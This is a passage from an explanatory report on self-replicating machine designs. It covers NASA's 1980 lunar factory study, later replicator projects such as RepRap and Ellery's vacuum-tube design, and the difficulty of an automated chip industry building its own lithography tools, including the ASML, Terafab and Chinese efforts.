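For parts, the team relied on the previous section's plausibility argument that the factory could make each familiar class of part. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* counts perhaps 300 manufacturing techniques in common use and proposes using only four: casting metal in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour as thin sheet, drawing molten basalt into thread, and cutting and finishing with lasers.

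The team had no parts list, so it assumed a "typical part" weighing 0.1 kg, which gives a 100-ton factory a million parts. It also assumed about 1,000 parts of each kind, and therefore about 1,000 kinds. A casting robot that makes moulds for 100 parts at a time would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or about one part every 30 seconds, to meet the one-year schedule. It could keep a sample of each kind of part as a pattern, and these patterns would weigh 100 kg in total. If a tenth of the parts needed further machining, a 5–10 kW laser could handle the work.

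The estimate of a million parts is probably cautious, since an aircraft of similar mass had about 100,000. The figure of 1,000 different kinds of part is an assumption, and the small pattern library and simple casting system both depend on it.

The processes also seem too imprecise for some parts. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts, and a laser can cut to about a hundredth of a millimetre per centimetre. That is good enough for brackets and housings, but rolling bearings generally need to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. The appendix's list of common parts also includes gaskets, seals and hoses, and it is not obvious how any of the four processes would make flexible versions of these.

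The team had an answer to the objection that a factory could not make the precise mirrors its lasers need. A laser is accurate enough to finish a roughly shaped mirror for another laser, so the factory could use its first laser to make the next. But the team conceded in the appendix that the question of parts and assembly closure "cannot be answered satisfactorily at the present time".

The case for electronics is weaker still. The team made sure that the factory would have the chemicals for chipmaking, and calculated that 4 kg of boron would be enough for one to ten tons of chips. That shows closure for the ingredients of chips, but the fabrication appendix leaves the chip plant itself to a separate paper by Zachary. Another appendix, *LMF Assembly Sector*, calls automatic electronics assembly "considerably beyond the state-of-the-art". In 1980 machines could insert components into circuit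 boards at high speed, but people still had to check that the finished circuits worked.

Final assembly was also unsolved. The design called for four mobile robots of about a ton each, which would build working machines from motors, pumps and other finished units, and make repairs. Nobody had attempted such a robot. General Motors had looked into assembling whole vehicles automatically and put the idea aside as too complex. Its most advanced experiment was a camera-guided machine that mounted wheels on cars. Speed was less of a worry, because the factory had to complete one assembly step about every 28 seconds and a laboratory robot could already assemble 17 parts in 162 seconds, or one every 9.5 seconds.

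Some of the obstacles of 1980 have since disappeared. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

### Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's factory

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center also produced a design, separate from the lunar factory. *Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), published in July 1980, presents this design and a 20-year programme for developing and demonstrating it. Von Tiesenhausen, who worked at Marshall, was also one of the four members of the summer team, whose report describes both designs.

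The LMF grows outward from its seed, whereas Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's factory builds complete, separate copies of itself. One section processes raw materials and another makes parts. The parts go either to a production plant, which turns them into useful goods, or to a "universal constructor", which builds the next factory. The constructor has a fixed station with the master computer and mobile units that travel to the new site.

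In one version, each factory builds three copies at the same time and then switches permanently to making goods. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories, and growth stops. In another version, each factory builds its three copies one after another, and there are 326 factories after nine cycles.

This factory is far larger than the LMF and may need gigawatts of power, roughly a thousand times the LMF's 1.7 MW. The team rejected nuclear power because a reactor would be too heavy and too difficult to copy, and instead assumed solar cells covering tens of square kilometres. Each factory must therefore make enough solar cells for its copies, in addition to its normal products. The team noticed that the two designs were converging, because both need materials processing, fabrication and assembly.

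### How fast the factories could multiply

Freitas and Gilbreath write that the LMF's output could reach about a million tons a year in 10 years. After 18 years of uninterrupted growth, they write, it would exceed 4 billion tons a year, roughly humanity's industrial output at the time. But their table gives 3.69 billion tons for year 18.

These are "working years", each equal to two calendar years in the table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. The million tons would therefore come 20 years after landing, and the 4 billion after 36.

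The projection also assumes that every factory helps to build every new one. Under simple doubling, each factory takes a year to build its own copy, so the number of factories doubles every year after the set-up year. If they all cooperate, two factories can build the third in half a year, three build the fourth in a third of a year, and so on. Each new factory starts work sooner, so the number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of 2.

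The team's formula for this case is T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, where T is the number of working years and N the number of factories. It appears to contain a slip. After the set-up year there is only one factory, which should need a full year to build the second, but the formula allows it half a year. Correcting this delays the whole projection by a year:

| Working years | Calendar years | Simple doubling (tons a year) | Cooperation, as published | Cooperation, corrected |
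|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.24 million | 455,000 |
| 18 | 36 | 13.1 million | 3.69 billion | 1.36 billion |

(The text of the report also gives output as 100 × log₂N, which would mean that 512 factories produced only 900 tons a year between them. The table correctly uses 100 × N.)

Under simple doubling, output would not reach a million tons a year until the fifteenth working year, and reaching 4 billion tons a year would take more than 26 working years, or over 50 calendar years. In September 1979, Frosch had told an audience in San Francisco that 100 tons of machinery could lead, after 20 years, to a capacity equivalent to making 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. That is about 9 million metric tons, seven times the study's most optimistic published figure for 20 calendar years.

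Simple doubling is a safer estimate of growth than full cooperation, which by the tenth working year would require more than 4,000 factories to share the work on each new one and finish it in about two hours. The team itself called this the "optimum case". Even doubling might not continue in a crowded field. Two other participants in the summer study, Taneja and Walsh, calculated that factories packed side by side soon enclose one another, leaving only those at the edge with room to build. The team replied that factories in the interior could keep contributing if the field had routes for moving materials outward. An output of 4 billion tons a year would also require 180 billion tons of soil a year, at an extraction ratio of 45 tons of soil per ton of output.

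In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team judged that lunar materials and available processing techniques were "probably sufficient" for a self-copying factory, but that a final design would require experiments first. It urged NASA to start at once on a laboratory robot that could assemble a copy of itself, and to have a factory working on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and NASA's new leaders did not fund the work. Von Tiesenhausen formally proposed another NASA study of how to achieve closure, but Freitas and Merkle report that nothing seems to have come of it.

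## How close have later self-replicating machine designs come?

No known machine has made a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Engineers have built robots that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made parts, and a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts, which people then assemble. More complete systems exist only as designs, most of which rely on imported electronics, at least at first.

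### What engineers have built

In 2001 Matt Moses, at the University of New Mexico, built a prototype of a construction machine meant to assemble a copy of itself. The machine was a manipulator made largely of snap-together plastic pieces, and it worked with more pieces of the same kinds. Moses had to make the pieces beforehand, and a person steered the machine.

A robot at Cornell University did better at assembly in 2005. It was a stack of four motorised cubes, and it built a second stack of four in about two and a half minutes, using cubes that the experimenters supplied. In 2025 engineers at Columbia University demonstrated rod-shaped modules that join into larger robots, which grow by adding spare modules. In both cases, every module came with its motors and controller already installed. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) likewise describes earlier robotic replicators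 as machines that put together prefabricated parts.

Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005. The RepRap printer makes parts by laying down melted plastic in layers, but it cannot assemble them. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second printer, and people put them together with components they had bought.

The project's developers say the printer makes about half of its own parts, counting by number and leaving out nuts, bolts and other fasteners. Suppose a printer has 200 fasteners and 100 other parts, of which it prints 50. Its closure is 50% by the developers' method, but 17% if the fasteners are counted. The parts it prints are also the easier ones to make. According to Ellery, a RepRap would still have to make its metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors, and something to replace the fasteners. It would then need a hand to assemble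 the parts, a way to find and mine raw materials, and a power source.

Freitas and Merkle's 2004 book surveys proposals and experiments since von Neumann and maps replicator designs along 137 dimensions, without ranking them. The dimensions include closure, the source of the machine's instructions, and the complexity of the parts it receives. The RepRap starts from plastic and the Cornell robot from finished modules, so they are far apart on the map even though people call both self-replicating.

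### Starting crude and importing the electronics

One way to avoid launching a chip plant is to let a lunar industry build one later. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes landing about 7.7 tons of machinery that cannot copy itself, including five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid assembly robots, which people on Earth control at first.

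This equipment builds a second generation that is cruder than the first. The second-generation machines are made of poor alloys, so they have to be heavier to be strong enough. Later generations improve, and Metzger and colleagues compare this progress to the advance of technology from the 1700s to the 2000s.

| Generation | Share of electronics made on the Moon | Main imports | Mass of each machine, relative to the first generation |
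|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Complete machines | 1 |
| 2 | None | Boxes of electronics, robots | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | Only crude components, such as resistors | Boxes of electronics, robots | 2.5 |
| 3 | 90% | Chips; motors, cameras, computers and sensors for robots | 1.5 |
| 4 | 95% | Chips, including those for the first chipmaking machines | 1 |
| 5 | 99% | The last 1% of electronics | 1 |
| 6 | 100% | Nothing | 1 |

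The electronics in the first set of machines weigh only about 390 kg, or 5% of the total. A set of the same mass that imported only its electronics would be 95% closed by mass. Making 90% of the electronics on the Moon would raise that to 99.5%, so the last three generations are mostly an effort to close the remaining 0.5%.

That effort is worthwhile because the industry keeps growing. If it never makes its own chips, the mass of chips launched from Earth has to grow exponentially too, and within a few decades that becomes too expensive. Growing fast before the industry can make its own electronics is expensive for the same reason. The faster version of the plan needs 41 tons from Earth in all and leaves 40,000 tons of machinery and as many as 100,000 robots on the Moon. The slower version keeps the industry at around 100 tons until it can make its own electronics. It needs only 12 tons from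 Earth, but it leaves just 156 tons of machinery and 60 robots on the Moon.

The percentages in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues chose. Their spreadsheet balances mass, energy and production time, but it has no list of parts, so it cannot show that the fifth generation could make a chip. They set aside 80 tons of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories for chipmaking. For the chipmaking machines, they rely on a forecast that robots will be able to build them on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth after another couple of decades of progress.

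The plan also depends on how fast its machines work. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine and the schedule stays the same, the mass delivered from Earth rises to about 83 tons. The main version assumes that each printer produces 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the commercial rate, a generation could take as long as ten years to build the next. A 300 kg printer that produces 0.1 kg an hour and has power 70% of the time needs almost six months to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues give about three months, which appears to be a mistake. They suggest printing moulds instead and casting most parts in them, which would be much faster.

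The asteroid design in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, whose robots carry a stock of vitamin parts, also starts with old technology but keeps using it. One rocket delivers a base station and four robots. According to the paper, these grow to 3,000 robots and more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment in about twelve years. The other equipment uses 18th- and 19th-century technology and follows simple mechanical programs, so it needs no chips. The robots do need chips, so the rocket carries several thousand circuit boards.

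### Keeping the operators

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, doubts that a fully autonomous factory is possible with current technology and suggests that developing one might take centuries. He instead proposes a "guided" factory that people run. People on Earth would control a factory on the Moon, while astronauts would live beside one on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid.

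The guided factory makes metals, plastics, propellant and simple machine parts, and imports its most complicated machinery. Shubov expects turbines to come from Earth, for example, as well as solar cells, whose semiconductor layers are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick and may be too difficult for a lunar base to make. The factory "doubles" when its mass, power supply and output of machines have all doubled, even if it hasn't produced an exact copy of itself.

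To estimate how quickly this could happen, Shubov calculates how long industrial machines take to produce their own mass. A machine that rolls steel plate takes about two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. He estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole chain from metal to finished parts, compared with almost six months for the slow printer above, and would use 3D printing only for a few uncommon parts. As with the chip machine, a rolling mill that produces its own weight in steel plate has not produced another rolling mill, but the comparison is still a good reason not to build a heavy industry around printers.

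The guided factory has lower closure than Metzger and colleagues' final generation, but it needs fewer inventions. Its weakness is that it needs more outside support as it grows. Shubov expects the number of astronauts to slightly less than double each time the factory doubles, and thinks total cargo from Earth may rise even after the factory starts growing exponentially.

He gives neither a closure ratio nor a seed mass, but he writes that a colony would have several million tons of structures and machinery after 10 to 12 doublings. If "several" means three, the colony would have started with roughly 700 to 3,000 tons, at least seven times the mass of NASA's 1980 seed.

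### Designing out the difficult parts

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, tries to remove the need for a chip plant. He estimates that a modern plant costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes, which he considers totally infeasible for a self-replicating system. His design uses older devices that a factory could make from a short list of lunar materials.

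| Usual part | Ellery's substitute |
|---|---|
| Microchips | Vacuum tubes made of nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar (an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy) |
| Rare-earth magnets in motors | Electromagnets with silicon-steel cores |
| Copper or aluminium wire | Kovar or nickel wire |
| Carbon-based plastics | Silicone plastics, used sparingly |
| Semiconductor light sensors | Selenium |
| Solar cells | Devices that release electrons when concentrated sunlight heats them |
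| Batteries | Flywheels with motors |

A vacuum tube controls a current of electrons flowing from a hot electrode through a vacuum. Tubes are simple enough that a factory might print them, and they can last for decades, as did one in a BBC transmitter that ran for 232,592 hours from 1935 to 1961. But each tube's electrode has to be heated to several hundred degrees or more, and a computer needs a great many tubes. Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking computer, had 2,400, whereas even a cheap modern control chip can have hundreds of thousands of transistors.

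Ellery proposes that the factory print a separate small circuit for each task instead of using general-purpose computers. Each circuit would be built from electronic "neurons" that add up their inputs and switch on or off. His group used a two-neuron circuit to steer a desktop robot around obstacles, but running a refinery is much harder, and the group had not yet printed any such circuit.

The magnets are easier to replace. Rare-earth elements are too scarce on the Moon for high-performance magnets, so Ellery chooses the "universal motor", which has coils on both its fixed and its moving parts. Such motors are common on Earth, for example in vacuum cleaners. They use some extra electricity, because a coil is magnetic only while current flows through it.

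The choice of wire looks less convincing. Ellery describes Kovar as a good conductor, but its electrical resistance is almost thirty times that of copper, so a motor wound with it would waste far more power as heat. Nickel, with about four times copper's resistance, would be better. Both metals require elements that are scarce in ordinary lunar soil. Ellery would mine these from the remains of metallic asteroids that struck the Moon, so his substitutions make mining harder even though they simplify manufacturing.

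Ellery concentrates on motors because he sees lathes, mills, pumps, excavators and printers as arrangements of motors. He argues that a system able to print a complete motor, with its controls and sensors, could print almost any machine. His group's first printed motor used wires that contract when heated, but friction from its rough plastic parts kept it from working properly. A metal version turned only about once a second. The group then moved to conventional motor designs. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017) reports motors with printed cores of iron particles in plastic, and another with a printed frame and coils made by a photographic process. People still assembled all of these motors by hand.

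He estimated at the time that a working prototype similar to the RepRap would take six years, until 2023. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) still presented printed motors as the key step. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) called self-replication a "near-term capability".

The design deliberately stops short of full closure. Making silicone requires hydrochloric acid, and the Moon has little chlorine, so the factory would import ordinary salt and recycle it. Ellery considers this a safety feature, because people on Earth could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding salt. The design may also have an unintended gap, because his recipe for silicone uses a copper catalyst and copper is not on his list of lunar materials.

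A factory that needs only a few materials may still be unable to sustain itself. In *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, Ellery (2025) adds a condition called vertical closure, defined by the ratio of physical output to physical input. Suppose a lunar plant makes 10 kg of tungsten a year but wears out 12 kg of tungsten tools and crucibles in the process. It can make every part it needs, but its ratio for tungsten is 0.83, so its stock of tungsten equipment will gradually shrink. If it wears out only 5 kg, the ratio is 2, and half the tungsten is available for growth. In effect, vertical closure applies the test of quantitative closure to the supply chain. The condition favours short chains, since every extra purification step uses up equipment and chemicals.

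### A probe that copies two-thirds of itself

Borgue and Hein's design is a much smaller machine, a space probe of about 70 kg that mines asteroids. A robotic arm scoops up material, and a 5 kg printer shapes it as "metal clay", a mixture of metal powder and an organic binder. Heating then burns off the binder and fuses the metal. A laser-based metal printer would make stronger parts but weigh over 100 kg, more than the whole probe. The metal would come from metallic asteroids and the binder from carbon-rich ones, so the probe would probably have to visit both kinds.

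The probe prints its frames, brackets, antennas and other mechanical parts. It carries enough chips, sensors, solar cells, lenses and wiring for a limited number of copies. Borgue and Hein expect it to replicate roughly 70% of its mass, but the masses they list, 47 kg replicated and 23 kg brought from Earth, give 67%. Even 67% is probably too high, because the 47 kg seems to include all of the mining equipment and the printer, and both contain wiring and electrical actuator parts that are listed as coming from Earth.

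A few percentage points of closure greatly change how many probes a mission needs before replication saves launch mass. A conventional probe, without the mining equipment and printer, would weigh 25 kg. Each copy of the replicating probe needs 23 kg of parts from Earth, so copying saves only 2 kg of launch mass per probe. These savings offset the extra mass of the first probe only if the mission needs at least 24 probes. If closure were exactly 70%, each copy would need 21 kg, and 13 probes would be enough. This is close to Borgue and Hein's conclusion that replication is worthwhile for missions of more than about a dozen probes.

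They kept the probe small partly because they thought AI in 2020 was too immature to manage a large factory without people. That judgement quickly became outdated. Their other reason was that machines for printing electronics and solar cells are too heavy and complex for a probe to copy. This reason does not depend on AI.

### Building with molecules

Freitas and Merkle argue that closure would be much easier for machines that build by placing individual atoms or molecules. A molecular manipulator could in principle make many different parts with the same few operations, so a new kind of part would need new instructions but no new tools, and the parts list would stay short. They suggest that such a manipulator might need only about 50 parts, compared with perhaps a million in NASA's lunar factory. Its building blocks would also be uniform, because molecules of the same kind are identical,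 whereas ore varies from batch to batch.

The argument is plausible, but 50 parts would not be the whole system. The manipulator would also need power, instructions, a clean working environment and a supply of very pure molecules. If a chemical plant outside the system boundary supplies the molecules, that plant does much of the difficult work.

No such manipulator exists. Researchers have moved single atoms with the tips of scanning microscopes since 1989, but those microscopes come from ordinary factories and cannot build one another. Metzger and colleagues leave nanotechnology out of their model for this reason.

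### The designs compared

| Design | Seed | Claimed closure | What comes from outside | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses's construction machine | One manipulator | No ratio | Ready-made parts, a human operator | Prototype only |
| RepRap | One desktop printer | About half of parts by number, without fasteners | Motors, electronics, metal parts, plastic, assembly | Yes |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tons at first, 12–41 tons in total | 100% by the sixth generation | Complete machines, then electronics, then only chips | No |
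| *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* | One base station and four robots | Nearly 100%, counting the parts it brings | Several thousand circuit boards | No |
| Shubov | Not given | "Almost all parts", no ratio | Complex machinery, human operators | No |
| Ellery | 1 ton, in a cost example | Close to 100% | Salt | Only some motors and a small control circuit |
| Borgue and Hein | About 70 kg, plus parts for copies | About 70% by mass | Electronics, solar cells, optics, wiring | No |
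| Molecular manipulator | Microscopic | All its own parts, by assumption | Pure molecules, power, instructions | No |

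## Could an automated chip industry make its own lithography tools?

Most of the designs in the previous section import their chips, at least at first, because making chips takes so much equipment. Chipmakers on Earth buy that equipment from specialist companies, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. An automated chip industry would have to build such machines itself to be fully closed. The mirrors, lasers and precision mechanics are probably bigger obstacles than the chips inside the machines, because the machines can run on older and simpler chips.

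### From wafer to packaged chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes seven steps for each layer, from deposition to resist removal, as shown in this table.

| Step | What happens | Machine |
|---|---|---|
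| Wafer making | A silicon crystal becomes polished discs | Crystal puller, wire saw, polisher |
| Deposition | A thin film forms on the wafer | Deposition chamber |
| Resist coating | A light-sensitive layer, the resist, covers the film | Coater |
| Lithography | Light projects the pattern onto the resist | Lithography machine |
| Baking and developing | Heat and chemicals fix the pattern in the resist | Developer |
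| Etching | Reactive gases remove the uncovered film | Etcher |
| Ion implantation | Charged atoms change how the silicon conducts (some layers only) | Ion implanter |
| Resist removal | The remaining resist comes off | Plasma or wet cleaner |
| Testing and cutting | The wafer becomes separate chips | Electrical tester, dicing saw |
| Packaging | Each chip gets connections and a protective case | Bonder, moulding press |

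The whole process can take six months and involves hundreds of steps, including inspections. The pattern for each layer comes from a mask, a plate that carries the design at several times its final size. Making masks requires another machine, usually an electron-beam writer.

A fab that could build its own lithography machines would still need to build about a dozen other kinds of machine. Most of these also come from a few countries. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) estimates that American, Japanese and European companies accounted for 91% of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2022. Lithography is the narrowest chokepoint, and it determines how small the features on a chip can be.

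### Inside an extreme-ultraviolet machine

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of the wavelength that older machines use. Because no ordinary lamp or laser produces enough of this light, a generator fires 50,000 tiny droplets of tin per second into a vacuum chamber, and a pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns each droplet into plasma, which emits the light. The German company TRUMPF makes the laser.

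Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Another German company, ZEISS, makes the two main optical units. The illumination system shapes the light and directs it at the mask, and the projection optics shrink the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The mirrors must also hold their position with a precision that ZEISS compares to redirecting a laser beam to hit a golf ball on the Moon.

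During exposure, two moving platforms called stages carry the mask and the wafer in opposite directions, and their alignment must be accurate to less than a nanometre. According to LightSource's company blog post *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, ASML makes the stages with specialist suppliers, while the Dutch firm VDL and others supply vacuum vessels and mechanical modules. ASML assembles the machine and develops the control software, which corrects the machine's settings for each exposure.

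How many parts this adds up to depends on who is counting:

| Equipment | Parts | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Optics of a standard EUV machine | Over 35,000 | About 3.5 tons |
| Projection optics of the newest type ("High-NA") | Over 40,000 | About 12 tons |
| Illumination system of the newest type | Over 25,000 | Over 6 tons |
| TRUMPF's new laser | Over 450,000 | Over 20 tons |
| Complete EUV machine | About 100,000 | Not given |

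The figures for the optics come from two ZEISS sources, the laser figure from Fabricating & Metalworking, and the figure for the complete machine from TrendForce. A machine cannot have fewer parts than its laser, so TrendForce's estimate of 100,000 parts must either leave out the laser or count large modules as single parts. The total including every screw is probably above half a million, comparable to the million parts that NASA's team assumed for its entire lunar factory.

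ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, nearly as many as Ford's River Rouge plant, though this figure covers the whole company rather than one type of machine. Suppliers provide about 80% of its bill of materials, and some cannot be replaced in the short run. ASML says that ZEISS's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can build, and that it would effectively have to stop doing business if ZEISS stopped deliveries for a long period.

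ZEISS spends months machining each High-NA mirror, and checking the mirrors requires a special vacuum chamber measuring 5 by 10 metres, according to Tom's Hardware. An automated industry would therefore have to make the polishing machines, measuring equipment and chamber as well as the mirrors.

An automated chip industry would also use much of this equipment only occasionally. ASML's *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* explains that the company needs relatively few of each part because it builds only several hundred machines a year. A smaller industry might need a new lithography machine every few years, and it would still have to own everything required to make one. However, about 95% of the machines ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use, so an industry that was only maintaining itself would need far more spare parts than new machines.

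### The chips inside the machine

Lithography machines contain chips in their motor drives, sensors, cameras and computers, and other lithography machines printed those chips. The industry has handled this circular dependence by using older machines to make the chips for newer ones. ASML introduced its current standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) platform in 2013 and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. Mass-produced EUV chips did not exist when the early machines were built, so their chips came from machines that used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, the previous technology.

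The first DUV machines likewise ran on chips made with still older machines, and the earliest chipmakers used masks drawn and cut by hand. A lithography machine can always run on chips at least one generation older than those it prints, because the first machine of each generation had to be built with chips that already existed.

For closure, an industry's lithography machines only need to run on chips that such machines can print. Those chips could be fairly old, even if the industry uses the same machines or better ones to print more advanced chips. ASML's PAS 5500 dates from the early 1990s, so it must be able to run on chips of that period. According to ASML, nearly all machines of this type are still working, and they produce around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones.

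Some of the PAS 5500's electronics are obsolete, and ASML has spent about ten years redesigning critical components so that the machines can run until at least 2035. A fab that could make chips of the right generation would still need the designs of the particular chips a machine uses, or someone to design substitutes.

The number of chips in a lithography machine is less of a problem than their variety. Suppose a machine contains 10,000 chips of one square centimetre each (an invented and probably generous figure). At 600 chips per wafer, they would fit on 17 wafers. With 30 layers per wafer, that is 510 exposures, which would take about two and a half hours on a machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour. But processors, memory, power electronics and image sensors need different manufacturing processes, so a fab might have to switch between several processes to make a few wafers of each.

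### What self-sufficiency would cost a region

The best-known estimates of the cost of closing the chip supply chain are for whole regions of the world, with all their people and other industries. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated that giving every region a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%.

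The price increase seems to consist of higher running costs plus a return on the extra investment. In the follow-up report for SIA and BCG, Varadarajan and colleagues estimate that today's global supply chain saves $45–125 billion a year. Global chip sales were about $412 billion in 2019, so a price rise of 35–65% would bring in an extra $144–268 billion. Subtracting the lost savings leaves $99–143 billion, which is 10–14% of the $1 trillion in extra investment and a plausible annual return for factory owners. This is a reconstruction, but it suggests that the estimate mainly reflects the cost of duplicating factories.

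The follow-up report instead describes current prices as 35–65% lower than they would be with local supply chains, which would mean that localization raises prices by 54–186%. The 2021 wording fits the other figures much better.

Both reports also mention at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region has more than 65% of the world market. The 2024 report repeats this count from 2021 without updating it. The count is a poor guide to how hard it would be to replace the supply at each point. A chemical that another region could start making within a year and a mirror that took decades to develop each count once. A step that two regions share equally is not counted, even if a third region has no way to do it.

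The trillion-dollar figure is also a poor guide to the cost of an automated industry. It covers several regions, so a single closed supply chain might cost much less. But each region can use existing machine shops, power stations and engineers, which a closed machine system would have to include. Money also doesn't guarantee that a region can make an EUV machine. China had put $142 billion into state-backed chip funds by the time of the 2024 report, and it still can't make one. SIA has an interest in the argument because its members profit from global trade, but nothing suggests that duplicating the supply chain would be cheap.

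### Terafab: one company, many steps

Tesla and SpaceX are trying to do much more of chipmaking in one place. Their joint venture, Terafab, is meant to secure chips for both companies and for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Yu, 2026, *Inside Terafab*). According to a Chinese summary of foreign press reports (吴, 2026, *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单*), the two companies have set aside $16.8 billion for a site in Grimes County, Texas, with a planned area of about 9.3 million square metres.

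Terafab plans to make masks, print wafers, and package and test chips on one site, work that the industry usually divides among several companies. Musk's companies hope this will let them design a chip in a few weeks instead of six to nine months. By 2032 they want to process a million wafers a month, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic (processors and similar chips). The memory output alone could rival Samsung's entire estimated capacity for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*.

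But Terafab will buy its lithography machines. It has told ASML that it may need as many as 100 EUV machines by 2030. At $400 million each, 100 would cost around $40 billion. The $16.8 billion would pay for only 42, with nothing left for buildings or other equipment, so it can only be a first instalment. The number of machines is reasonable for the planned output. If each machine exposed 220 wafers an hour, ASML's figure for its standard model, and ran 80% of the time, 100 machines could print about 13 EUV layers on each of a million wafers a month.

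ASML could not easily deliver them. It shipped 48 EUV machines in total in 2025, so Terafab's order would take about two years of production at that rate. 凤凰网's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026), another Chinese report, cites insiders who say ASML has left almost all of the possible order out of its internal forecasts because it considers Musk's plan too aggressive.

Terafab was due to receive its first EUV machine by the end of 2026, but the date has slipped to early 2027. 凤凰网 blames an unfinished test line at Terafab, whereas 吴 describes a delay in ASML's deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* gives a later date and suggests that the machine could then sit idle until the building is ready, which fits 凤凰网's explanation better. Terafab aims to start trial production in mid-2027 at the earliest and volume production in the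 third quarter of 2028. Even experienced chipmakers usually take three to five years to build an advanced fab, and Musk has admitted that he is not sure Terafab will meet its schedule. Tesla is negotiating with Intel to make its next AI chips if Terafab is late.

If everything goes to plan, Terafab will resemble Ford's River Rouge plant. It would show that one organisation can combine many steps of chipmaking, but would not bring the industry much closer to making its own equipment.

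### China's attempt to build the machines

China's programme is a more direct test, because the Netherlands and the United States restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and China is trying to build its own. By the end of 2026 it was making DUV machines in small numbers but had not made chips with an EUV machine of its own.

In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai began producing immersion DUV machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the first machines were due to reach the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT that year. The machines can print 28-nanometre-class chips in a single exposure and 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures. (These names refer to generations of technology, not the size of any particular feature.) *China's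 first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the step as a move towards "limited commercial deployment".

A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to make such machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews presents the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters, but whether it contradicts their forecast depends on what counts as commercial scale. The Chinese programme is aiming for five machines a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*), while ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*). China may therefore be close to qualitative closure for DUV lithography, but it is far from throughput closure. Even qualitative closure is uncertain, because an assembled machine may contain imported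 parts.

EUV is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype 15-watt light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes it as three to five years from mass production. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2025. With the same optics and resist, exposure at 15 watts would take about 67 times as long. The company says 90% of the source's components are Chinese, but the light source is only one module of the machine.

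Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University notes that China announced a less advanced lithography machine some years ago, and he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He and a colleague also see political and financial reasons to publicise prototypes early. Their scepticism is reasonable, although the July news is a reminder that outside forecasts can underestimate this programme's progress as well as overestimate it.

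China has a large pool of engineers, a complete range of heavy industry and many ASML machines to study, and its toolmakers already do well in etching and deposition. If lithography is still this difficult for China, it would probably be at least as difficult for a small automated industry with no outside suppliers.

### Settling for older or slower machines

A closed industry could choose to make an easier machine. The smallest feature an optical machine can print follows the Rayleigh criterion:

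smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ reflects how well the rest of the process works. This table uses k₁ = 0.3 for every machine and typical values of NA.

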